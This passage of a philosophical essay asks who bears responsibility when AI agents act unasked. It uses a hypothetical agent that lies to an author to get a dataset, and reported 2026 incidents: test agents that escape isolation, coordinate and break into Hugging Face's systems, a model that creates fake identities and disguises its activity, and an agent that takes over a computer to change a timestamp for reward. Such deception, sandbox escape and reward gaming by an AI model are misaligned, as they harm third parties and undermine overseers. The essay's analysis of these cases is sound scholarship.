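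Profiles help because a system can score high on one dimension and low on another. The researcher could have reduced the weekend agent's efficacy without reducing its autonomy by not giving it access to her mailbox. It could still have worked just as independently for 63 hours, but with much less power to affect other people.

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Chai and Railton describe agency in terms of seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser extent.

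| Capacity | What it involves | The weekend agent |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Detecting features of its surroundings, its own state and the actions open to it | Found that a dataset was missing and that it could send mail |
| Goal-directedness | Having goals and using its resources to reach them | Worked towards the reproduction |
| Expectation | Estimating the value of possible actions | Presumably expected an official reason to persuade the author |
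| Decision-making | Selecting and starting an action | Chose to write to the author |
| Planning and self-monitoring | Forming and carrying out a sequence of actions over time | Took 4,000 steps |
| Learning | Revising expectations when results differ from them | Could adapt during the run, but may retain nothing afterwards |
| Autonomy | Using the other six without outside control | Worked for 63 hours without intervention |

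On this approach, even a sponge larva can count as an agent with a low profile. It has only the precursor of a nervous system and can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. A grain of sand may follow a similar path, but only because the current carries it. Whether we call a thermostat an agent hardly matters on this view, because its profile would be far lower than the weekend agent's.

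Chai and Railton also note that people still set most of the final goals of AI agents, which are free only to form subgoals and carry out plans. Popa argues in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that this dependence prevents AI systems from being morally responsible. She accepts that they can identify and pursue goals, but argues that they rely on human goals and on values that people built into their design. She therefore wants judgements of responsibility to consider how people designed and used a system.

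Dependence of this kind doesn't show that an AI system can't act. *Interrogating artificial agency* argues that artificial agents could still act even if their agency were parasitic on human agency. An employee who takes on a goal from his employer still does the work himself. We hold him responsible for how he does it because he can object to the goal or refuse to pursue it by dishonest means. So Popa's point counts more against the AI agent's responsibility than against its agency.

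### Must an agent set its own norms?

Enactivists, who ground agency in the way living things organise themselves, would deny that the weekend agent acted. Fourie reports three conditions that they think are necessary and together sufficient for agency:

- **Individuality:** the system itself creates the boundary between it and its surroundings, so that an observer doesn't have to draw one.
- **Normativity:** the conditions for the system's own existence determine what counts as going well or badly for it.
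- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system actively regulates its exchanges with its environment.

A bacterium is a simple example. It builds the membrane that separates it from the water around it, it dies if it doesn't find food, and it can swim towards food. Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions to current language models and conclude that they are not agents.

Their conclusion concerns language models, whereas an AI agent also has tools, a log and sometimes a memory. These additions help it meet the third condition, since the weekend agent ran programs and decided whom to write to. They don't help much with the other two. We choose whether to count the mailbox or the rented computer as part of the agent. The researcher set the standard for success, and failing to reproduce the analysis wouldn't have threatened the agent's existence the way failing to find food threatens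 a bacterium's.

An enactivist could accept every row of the table above and still say that the capacities don't add up to agency. On that view, the author was misled without anyone deceiving them, as a traveller can be misled by a mirage. But a mirage doesn't change to suit what a particular traveller is likely to believe, whereas the AI agent gave a researcher the kind of reason that would persuade a researcher. We need to mention the AI agent's aim and information to explain why it did so, which makes the functional account more useful for explaining the message. The enactivist account is more relevant to whether anything can matter to the AI agent, and therefore to whether punishing it makes sense.

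### Engineered values

Cats and other minimal agents aren't morally responsible for what they do, so being an agent isn't enough for moral responsibility. Philosophers who deny that machines can be responsible usually argue that machines lack something else responsibility requires, which for Sparrow is the ability to suffer.

Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), see a weakness in this strategy. Whatever capacity the philosopher names, engineers can reply that they will build it into the next generation of robots. So Hakli and Mäkelä assume for the sake of argument that engineers succeed in building robots with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on their values. They argue that even these robots might not be responsible for what they did, because responsibility also depends on how the robots came to have these capacities.

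They rely on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, every day, and enjoys almost all of it. Her equally talented colleague Beth cares more about other things, for reasons she has thought through over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he has brainwashers secretly replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now loves working all day, and when she reflects on her new life, she fully approves of it. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, even though their minds are now alike in every relevant respect. If he is right, autonomy depends partly on a person's history.

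Mele explains the difference through what he calls pro-attitudes, such as values and preferences. Someone holds a pro-attitude under compulsion if two things are true:

1. She can't shed it, because her psychology prevents her from voluntarily bringing about the conditions that would let her get rid of it or greatly weaken it.
2. She didn't arrange for this herself.

Beth's new devotion to philosophy meets both conditions, so it isn't authentically hers.

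Hakli and Mäkelä argue that the same holds for robots. A robot can learn from experience and even surprise its designers, but it needs some objective before it will do anything, including learn. In reinforcement learning, for example, engineers write a reward function that scores the robot's behaviour, and the robot learns to behave in ways that score well. The robot didn't choose this objective and can't get rid of it, and the objective shapes everything the robot learns. Actions that stem from it are therefore not autonomous in the way responsibility requires.

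The brainwashers destroyed Beth's own values, whereas a new robot has none to lose. Mele anticipates this difference by imagining a devil that creates an agent with certain values already fixed. Mele still counts those values as compelled, even though the agent had no prior control over its mind for the devil to override.

The argument needs some adjustment for a system like the weekend agent. A reward function shapes a system during training and leaves it with dispositions that nobody specified individually. Hakli and Mäkelä could say that the company still engineered those dispositions, and that the AI agent could not shed them between Friday and Monday. That seems true of the weekend agent, but it is less clear that this is enough to excuse the agent.

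### Does upbringing raise the same problem?

People don't choose their genes or their parents either. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that outside influences can determine what someone is like without undermining their autonomy, depending on the kind of influence. They imagine a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After some years he begins to doubt what he is doing, goes through a crisis and becomes a peace activist. They find this story plausible for a human but wonder whether we could even imagine it for a robot.

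They also accept, however, that the source of a compelled value need not be a manipulator or any other agent. That makes it harder to separate robots from people. Evolution presumably gave most parents an attachment to their children that they didn't arrange and couldn't shed. We still blame a father who lies about his address to get his son into a better school. We blame him because he can weigh his attachment against other people's claims, not because he could get rid of it.

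If that ability is what matters, engineers might be able to build it. Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that a robot would only be using one engineered value to criticise another, just as Beth approves of her life by standards that the brainwashers gave her. But the mercenary also needed a standard to judge his father's values by, and he must have acquired it from somewhere.

*Designing responsible agents* (2025) answers them by comparing artificial agents with "design cases", which are imaginary agents, such as one created by the devil, that seem to lack responsibility because someone designed them. Philosophers have offered several replies to such cases, and the paper argues that each leaves room for responsible artificial agents. It holds that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility. The replies differ in how severely they restrict the design, so building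 a responsible agent might be fairly easy on one theory and very hard on another. This is a claim about what is possible, and it doesn't show that any existing AI agent is responsible.

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, is closer to Hakli and Mäkelä. He thinks design works like covert manipulation, because designers determine the beliefs and desires from which a machine makes its choices. But he allows that a "weak" design, one that is abstract enough, might influence a machine so little that we could hold it responsible. He leaves open whether anyone could say where weak design begins.

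The company that trained the weekend agent probably gave it only broad dispositions, and nobody there chose the lie. Training could still have made lying very likely without anyone wanting this, just as a careless builder can build a crooked wall. To know how strongly training influenced the agent, we would have to know how differently it might have behaved.

Chai and Railton use the word "upbringing" for much the same process that Hakli and Mäkelä regard as engineering. Children begin at three or four to resist adults' requests that they see as harmful or unfair. Chai and Railton want AI agents to acquire some independence of this kind, because an agent that did whatever its user wanted would be dangerous if the user were malicious. They also warn that AI agents lack the social instincts that people evolved.

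Upbringing and manipulation may differ mainly in whether they leave someone able to question what she was taught. A good parent expects her child to disagree with her eventually, while Beth's dean made sure Beth wouldn't disagree with him. Hakli and Mäkelä give good reason to look at an AI agent's history, but they don't show that every engineered history rules out responsibility. There is a simpler reason to doubt that the weekend agent was responsible. It could no doubt have written a good essay on honesty, but nobody has shown that it understood why it shouldn't deceive this author or could have held back for that reason.

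### Could the AI agent carry a share?

Some philosophers give machines a smaller share of the responsibility. Christian Neuhäuser suggested that artificial agents could carry some responsibility as relatively independent parts of a hybrid agent. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* replies that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't be partly responsible either. This is persuasive because a share of moral responsibility is still moral responsibility. If the weekend agent isn't the kind of thing that can be blamed, it can't take even 30% of the blame.

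This doesn't refute Hanson. The paper mentions him as someone who thinks machines could be partly responsible, but refuting his claim about joint responsibility requires showing that the whole isn't fit to be responsible.

Hakli and Mäkelä's work on human groups suggests how one might do this. People create a group for their own purposes, and each member controls his or her part in what it does. Hakli and Mäkelä infer that the members, not the group, are ultimately responsible. If a committee votes to lie to the public, for instance, we can look at how each member voted.

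They recognise that this argument doesn't fully carry over to robots, which at some point begin to act without continuous human control. It doesn't fully carry over to the weekend case either. The researcher controlled what she did on Friday, but not the AI agent's part, which was the lie. So if responsibility passes down to the human member, she is responsible for delegating carelessly, and nobody is morally responsible for the lie. Whether this is a responsibility gap depends on whether blaming her for carelessness is enough, as blaming the owner for carelessness usually is when a dog bites someone.

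Courtenage is more willing to hold groups responsible. He thinks a suitably organised company can qualify because its decisions draw on the free choices of its human members. A hybrid agent might qualify on the same grounds if human judgement informed its decisions, but no human judgement went into the decision to deceive the author.

Fourie notes that the philosopher Virginia Held made a related distinction in 1970. Held thought a random collection of people can't be morally responsible, but a collection with a procedure for making decisions can. The researcher and the AI agent had no procedure for deciding together whether to contact a stranger.

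### Legal agency without moral agency

A system might have a place in the law even if it is unfit for moral blame. Fourie starts from Kant's distinction between legality, which is about how people's outward choices can fit together, and morality, which is also about the motives behind those choices. An entity's actions can therefore have legal consequences even if it has no conscience.

He also separates legal personhood from legal agency. A legal person can hold rights and duties, whereas a legal agent can create, change or end them by acting. A newborn baby is a legal person but can't sign a contract.

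Fourie distinguishes moral from legal agency, individual from collective, and human from non-human. Combining these distinctions gives eight kinds of agency, which he sorts by how widely people accept them.

| Kind of agency | Example | How Fourie classifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral, individual, human | An adult | Conventional |
| Legal, individual, human | An adult who is competent to make contracts | Conventional |
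| Legal, collective, non-human | A corporation | Conventional |
| Moral, collective, human | A nation that bears guilt for an atrocity | Contested |
| Legal, collective, human | A nation that owes reparations | Contested |
| Moral, collective, non-human | A corporation with moral obligations of its own | Contested |
| Legal, individual, non-human | An animal, or possibly an AI system | Controversial |
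| Moral, individual, non-human | An AI system as a moral agent | Controversial |

He thinks it unlikely that any AI system belongs in the last row, but wants lawyers to consider the row above it, partly because of recent incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions during security tests. Where we can trace an AI system's actions to its developers, their managers or a company, he thinks the accepted kinds of agency may be enough. He doubts they will be enough if a system acts persistently and independently, in ways that are hard to detect and that we can't adequately attribute to any particular human decision.

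Giving such a system legal agency would mean recognising that it can create legal consequences through its own actions. Fourie presents this as an extra layer of accountability that wouldn't replace the responsibility of developers, owners and deployers. He admits that it would then be harder to decide what duties and rights the system should have and what should happen when it breaks the rules.

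The typology has no category for a mixture of people and machines. Fourie counts an agent as human only if it is a human individual or a collective of human individuals, so the researcher and the AI agent together would be a non-human collective, even though one of them is human. They would share a category with corporations, whose legal agency is conventional. But nobody registered this pair as a company, it owns nothing, and a court couldn't summon it. The philosopher Peter French argued that a corporation acts in its own right because it has an organisational chart and rules that turn its members' decisions into a corporate one. The researcher and the AI agent have neither. Hybrid agency would need its own row in the table and an account of what makes a mixed pair a single legal agent.

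### What would a penalty do?

Chai and Railton also take corporations as their model. Courts fine companies and break them up without supposing that a company has a unified mind or feels guilt. Chai and Railton think AI agents could be accountable in much the same sense, because they pursue goals, can follow or break norms, and can do better or worse at achieving their goals. Limiting an AI agent's resources could then be a punishment that it learns from.

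For now, they place responsibility with the producer or the user. They think this will become harder to sustain. Their example is a self-driving car that has passed every safety test but causes an accident while the person in it is taking proper care. Köhler would say that nobody is responsible for this accident. The victim may still need money, but an insurance scheme could pay without anyone treating the car as an agent.

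A penalty would have little effect on the weekend agent. Its 500-euro budget was the researcher's money, so a fine would punish her. The agent could learn from losing its e-mail access only if it carried something over from this run to the next, and nothing guarantees that it does.

It may also be hard to say what we would be penalising. Chai and Railton point out that a single process may involve several AI agents, and that companies continually update or replace them. A corporation keeps its name and debts when its staff change, but if the company that supplied the weekend agent replaces the underlying model, it isn't obvious that the new system should inherit the old one's record.

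### Letting people off

Critics of treating an AI system as a separate agent worry that it would give people someone else to blame. Johnson and Verdicchio describe how calling computer programs agents can make it seem that they could also be moral agents and bear responsibility, especially when something has gone wrong. People may then stop asking about those who built and used the programs.

This worry has some basis in how companies work. Shareholders normally risk only the money they have invested, which is one reason people set up companies, so a company's separate status does shield the people behind it. If AI agents could owe damages themselves, a business might use agents with very little money to do its riskiest work. Fourie insists on an additional layer of responsibility, but that would prevent this only if the law made clear that the other layers stayed in place.

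A California law, Assembly Bill 316, does something like this. It took effect in January 2026 and applies to lawsuits against people or companies that developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Defendants can't argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though the law doesn't deny that AI systems act autonomously.

It also doesn't make every developer or user liable. The person suing still has to prove the rest of the case, and defendants can dispute causation, argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, or point to someone else's fault. If the weekend case came under Californian law, the company couldn't argue that the AI agent decided to lie by itself, but it could argue that it had tested the agent carefully and had no reason to expect a lie. Much would then depend on what its tests had found. The researcher could make a similar argument,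 but it would be weaker if she had known that the agent could send messages without her approval.

So a court could accept that the AI agent was a separate agent and still hold the researcher or the company liable. The worry about blame is a reason to be careful about the consequences we attach to separate agency, but not a reason to deny it.

### Asking the AI agent to explain itself

The author might write back on Monday to ask why the message mentioned a rule that doesn't exist. An AI agent based on a language model could at least have the kind of discussion that Nyholm thought a self-driving car couldn't have. It could admit that the claim was false, say that it had been trying to complete its task, and apologise.

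An AI agent could explain the sentence it wrote and apologize for it, which a car or a guard dog can't do, but the author would have reason to be wary. The explanation might not match what actually led the agent to write the sentence, and the apology wouldn't commit it to anything if it started its next task with no memory of this one. It might be able to delete the confidential records, but only if the researcher let it, and the author would need somebody else to confirm that it had. The researcher can check the log, tell the author what she found and decide who may keep the records. If she had the AI agent reply in her name, the author would get a second letter that the researcher hadn't written.

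## Which description fits actions nobody asked for?

When AI agents take an action nobody asked for, the best description is usually that the agents chose the action and people are responsible for building or releasing them. This combines the separate-agent description with the instrumental view. Hybrid agency fits less well because the people who set the task had no part in choosing the unrequested action. Incidents from 2026 are harder tests of the four descriptions than the weekend agent, especially an attack in which hundreds of AI agents worked together.

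### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company didn't know whose agent it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the attack during a test.

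The test, ExploitGym, gives an AI agent software with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to know how good its models were at attacking computers so that it could decide what safeguards they needed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the instructions allowed only the specified weakness and warned that an agent would fail if it used another method. Two investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of a model for their analysis.

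The agents ran on isolated computers, and OpenAI didn't intend them to communicate with one another or reach the internet. They could install software through a shared internal service. They used this service to leave each other messages, and exploited flaws in it to get online.

Many of the agents had tasks they probably couldn't complete. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be attacked through the specified weakness, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board.

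OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. The company adds in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it hadn't extended other protections to these tests, including the monitors that search a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

People were watching in other ways, and they could have stopped the tests. OpenAI gives the dates in its technical report.

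| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | Leaders who handled the July incident didn't know how much this mattered |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents in an ExploitGym test | Advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | The shared service had failed, and staff found evidence of unauthorised control | Took it offline, rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July |
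| 17 July | Hugging Face had disclosed the attack a day earlier | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A security alert showed unusual activity on OpenAI's systems | Began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The activity appeared to be connected to the attack | Told Hugging Face, and announced it publicly the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The staff who investigated the alert on 27 June had traced it to agents using the shared service as a message board. Hugging Face ended the attack on 13 July by cutting off the remaining agents, a week before OpenAI realised it was involved.

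It is less clear who has accepted responsibility. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "we had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models". In August OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that weaknesses in how it handled early warnings had contributed, but it named no individuals. Fourie observes that nobody has ascribed the agents' actions either to the company as a whole or to the developers who set up the test. The August statement goes some way towards ascribing them to the company, since OpenAI admits that its safeguards and procedures fell short. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but that does not rule out negligence.

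### Fake identities and a changed timestamp

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Fourie writes that in the Institute's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5, then an unreleased Anthropic model, researched the maintainers of a piece of software, created several fake identities, and tried to manipulate one maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, the model altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

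This is the closest real case to the weekend agent, because the model tried to deceive a person to get past an obstacle. It is also better evidence of intent, because the weekend agent might not have checked whether its claim about the journal was true, whereas it is hard to invent several people without representing them as invented. The model's attempt to hide what it had done suggests that it also represented how its behaviour would look to someone else.

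OpenAI found a smaller case when it reviewed its training records after the attack on Hugging Face. An agent had to save a post on a practice social media site so that the post's "updated" time showed a particular date and hour. The site offered no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, found a way to take full control of the computer it was working on, and used this to change the time. The training system rewarded the agent, which can make similar behaviour more likely.

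The agent produced exactly the result someone had asked for, but it did so by taking over the computer, which nobody had asked it to do. The case is useful mainly for distinguishing an unrequested method from an unrequested outcome.

### Failures from testing and training

All three cases are failures from testing or training, so we can't use them to estimate how often AI agents misbehave in ordinary work. Much of that work may go as well as Sumner's supervised rewrite of Bun. Even in the Hugging Face case, only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched used the main message board.

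The conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its customers can get, and tasks that may have had no solution. The company calls the incident an outlier that needed several rare things to happen together. It later found that a model's tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and it is assessing its own product, but the result is a reason not to assume that the public version would have behaved the same way.

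Unusual cases can still show where a description fails. Hybrid agency is easy to apply when an AI agent does what its user wanted, because it then matters little whose action it was.

### The four descriptions compared

| Description | Hugging Face attack | Fake identities | Changed timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid agent | Poor: no person took part in deciding on the attack | Poor: nothing suggests that a person chose the deception | Partial: the agent produced the requested result by its own method |
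| Instrument | Good on who should have contained the agents, but nobody aimed them at Hugging Face | Good, though the maker and the tester were different organisations | Good: the agent was carrying out a set task |
| Mediation | Good on how the message board changed the agents' aims, weak on who should answer | Good on how a false name could influence the maintainer | Little to explain, since the agent influenced nobody |
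| Separate agent | Good on where the plan came from, but unclear whether there was one agent or hundreds | Good on where the deception came from | Good on where the method came from |

The instrumental view is hard to apply to the Hugging Face attack because people normally use an instrument on something, and nobody at OpenAI used the agents on Hugging Face. Similarly, the owner of an escaped dog doesn't use it on the people it bites. But Köhler's norms also cover people who breed and train animals, whether or not anyone sent the animal anywhere. The view therefore fits if we base responsibility on making and keeping the agents rather than on using them.

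In the Institute's case, both Anthropic, which made the model, and the Institute, which tested it, had duties of this kind. A breeder who hands a dog to an examiner should say what he knows about it, and the examiner has to provide a secure place to examine it. How responsibility divides between the two organisations would depend on what Anthropic already knew about the model and what it had told the Institute.

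Unlike the other views, the mediation view explains how the agents' goals changed during the Hugging Face attack. Latour mentioned that a goal can get lost in a maze of subordinate ones, and this seems to have happened to some of the agents. They began by trying to solve a task, moved on to deceiving the program that scored it, and ended up gathering access and credentials in case other agents needed them. In another case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. A second agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation, although no agent there had the authority to approve anything.

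The changed timestamp is the easiest case for hybrid agency. People set the goal, the agent reached it, and the training system rewarded the result, so we might say they changed the time together. But a reward isn't an endorsement if nobody saw what the agent did to earn it. The people who built the training system wanted the result but had no part in the method, and they would presumably have withheld the reward if they had known about it.

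### Did the evaluators take part in the attack?

By Hanson's test, the people who set the ExploitGym tasks belong to the agency that attacked Hugging Face, since the agents wouldn't have been running without them. So do ExploitGym's creators, who unintentionally included impossible tasks. The test also includes the people whose Hugging Face credentials the agents found in public, and Hugging Face's own servers, which carried out the agents' commands, so the attacker would include part of its victim. The deceived author in the weekend case raised the same problem, but here it involves far more people.

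Nyholm's view gives the evaluators a better-defined role, as the people who set the agents' goal and could stop them. But while the researcher wanted a reproduction, which the weekend agent's lie helped to produce, the evaluators wanted an accurate measurement of what the models could do. The agents tried to fake a pass, which would have made the measurement wrong, so they were working against the evaluators' purpose.

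Suppose an examiner sets an exam with some unanswerable questions, and the candidates break into another school to find out how their papers will be marked. The examiner set the exam they were trying to pass, and he may have been careless about the questions or about locking the doors. But it would be very strange to say that he and the candidates committed the burglary together.

The evaluators told the agents to retrieve a flag but excluded other methods, and the agents discussed this restriction at length while looking for ways around it. The evaluators' purpose therefore still matters, even though the agents were trying to get credit for retrieving the flag. Baum and colleagues would call the agents' behavior a compliance failure, because people had specified the restriction clearly. OpenAI bears some responsibility for that failure, but this doesn't make the evaluators partners in the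 break-in.

OpenAI's training probably contributed more to the attack than the evaluators' instructions did. The company had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents through an official tool. It later found that attempts to probe the system around a task and serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more common during one of the training runs behind that model. The training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. OpenAI therefore helped to shape the dispositions behind the attack, as a trainer shapes a dog's, though nobody there decided that the agents should attack anyone.

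### Is an evaluator a user or a supervisor?

A user wants what an AI agent produces. The evaluators wanted the flags only as proof that an agent had succeeded, so they were not quite users.

This affects how we judge the decision to remove safeguards. A user who switches off a safety feature to work faster is usually taking a risk for her own convenience. OpenAI had a better reason, because testers can't see what a model could do if it refuses their dangerous requests. If nobody ran such tests, people would have to choose safeguards without knowing what they were guarding against.

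That reason covers some of the missing safeguards better than others. Blocking dangerous requests would have spoiled the measurement, but monitors that only read the agents' reasoning and alerted staff would not have, so the purpose of the test did not require leaving them off. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It worked this out afterwards, when it knew what behaviour to look for, so the older monitors might have done less well.

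Whether the evaluators were supervisors depends on what we expect of a supervisor. OpenAI could stop the tests and received alerts when certain things went wrong, which is more supervision than the researcher gave her agent over the weekend. But in Nyholm's stronger examples, a supervisor pays attention to the work and is ready to intervene, and nobody was following most of these agents. The staff who looked into the alert on 27 June came closest to this kind of supervision. They saw some of what the agents were doing and considered whether to stop them, but made a judgement that turned out to be wrong.

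OpenAI has since changed what it expects of people in their position. After the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The evaluators are perhaps most like keepers, who have to contain something dangerous while studying it. Suppose a trainer takes the muzzles off some dogs to see how hard they can bite, and relies on the fence around his yard. If they escape through a hole that nobody could have found, we might call it an accident. If he had mended another hole three days earlier and put the dogs straight back, he is more to blame. OpenAI's case is similar. The agents used flaws that nobody had known about, which counts in OpenAI's favour, but it had also restarted the tests two days after finding that someone or something had taken control of the shared service.

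### A composite made mainly of machines

Even if the evaluators didn't take part, a composite agent made up of AI agents may have carried out the attack. The message board behind it began when one agent concluded that its task was impossible and asked others for help. Within hours, over 50 agents were using it. By 13 July, about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues think around 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

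The agents exchanged tips and also coordinated their work. One with a large budget took over the first agent's notes and began assigning work, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that could be traced to it. Agents claimed ownership of shared files and called for holds and vetoes. When the owner of one file stopped responding and the file disappeared, another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and put up a replacement. The owner later thanked that agent. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others.

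Yet their organisation often broke down. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when none replied. Some overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to pause. On 13 July, agents began signing messages cryptographically after one had accidentally impersonated another. Even then, at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

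Held's distinction between a random collection and one with a decision procedure doesn't settle which description fits, because the agents had procedures but followed them unevenly. Their level of organisation was somewhere between that of a crowd and that of a company. They were also unusually alike. Wijk and colleagues noticed that the agents understood very cryptic messages immediately, possibly because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Some of what looks like joint planning may therefore have been many copies reacting to the same situation in the same way.

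Even so, the agents met Bratman's conditions for acting together better with each other than with any person. They adjusted their plans to one another and sometimes treated commitments as binding. One agent had promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another told it to "please honor commit", and the first agent decided in its reasoning to do so, though the investigators couldn't confirm that it followed through. Gilbert would deny that either agent owed the other anything, but the request resembles the kind of claim she thinks partners can make on each other.

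The agents' motives also make it hard to attribute the attack to people. Most of the agents discussed on the board already knew how to work out their flags, but they believed that a scoring program would read their records and fail them for getting the flag improperly. An AI classifier examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in the scoring program, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping their peers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly about understanding the scoring, whereas OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions.

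In fact, OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag. The attack couldn't have improved the agents' scores, and we can explain it only by mentioning a false belief that the agents held and the evaluators didn't. This is a strong reason to describe the AI systems as separate agents, at least in List and Pettit's undemanding sense.

Fortune (2026) suggested in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought it "wasn't trying to break things". The employee may well be right, but Fortune's suggestion is hard to reconcile with the later evidence, because agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task. One noted that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". A few refused to take part. When one agent suggested e-mailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the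 idea as manipulation. These agents therefore ruled out something close to what the weekend agent did, while continuing to break into a company's servers.

Much of this evidence comes from the agents' own written reasoning, which may not match what led them to act. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse it. They found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the agents' records contained faked entries, though the ones they found were all small experiments. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. The investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

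Suppose we count the 700 agents as one composite agent. Hakli and Mäkelä would trace a human group's responsibility to its members, but if present AI systems are at most minimal agents, no member of this group could be responsible. Hanson would need to include a person to supply the awareness that responsibility requires, but nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening. The people involved are responsible for what they did before and around the attack, when they trained the agents, ran the tests and misjudged the warnings.

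People also had to tell Hugging Face whose agents had attacked it. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. In the records they examined, Wijk and colleagues found at most six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none that had tried.
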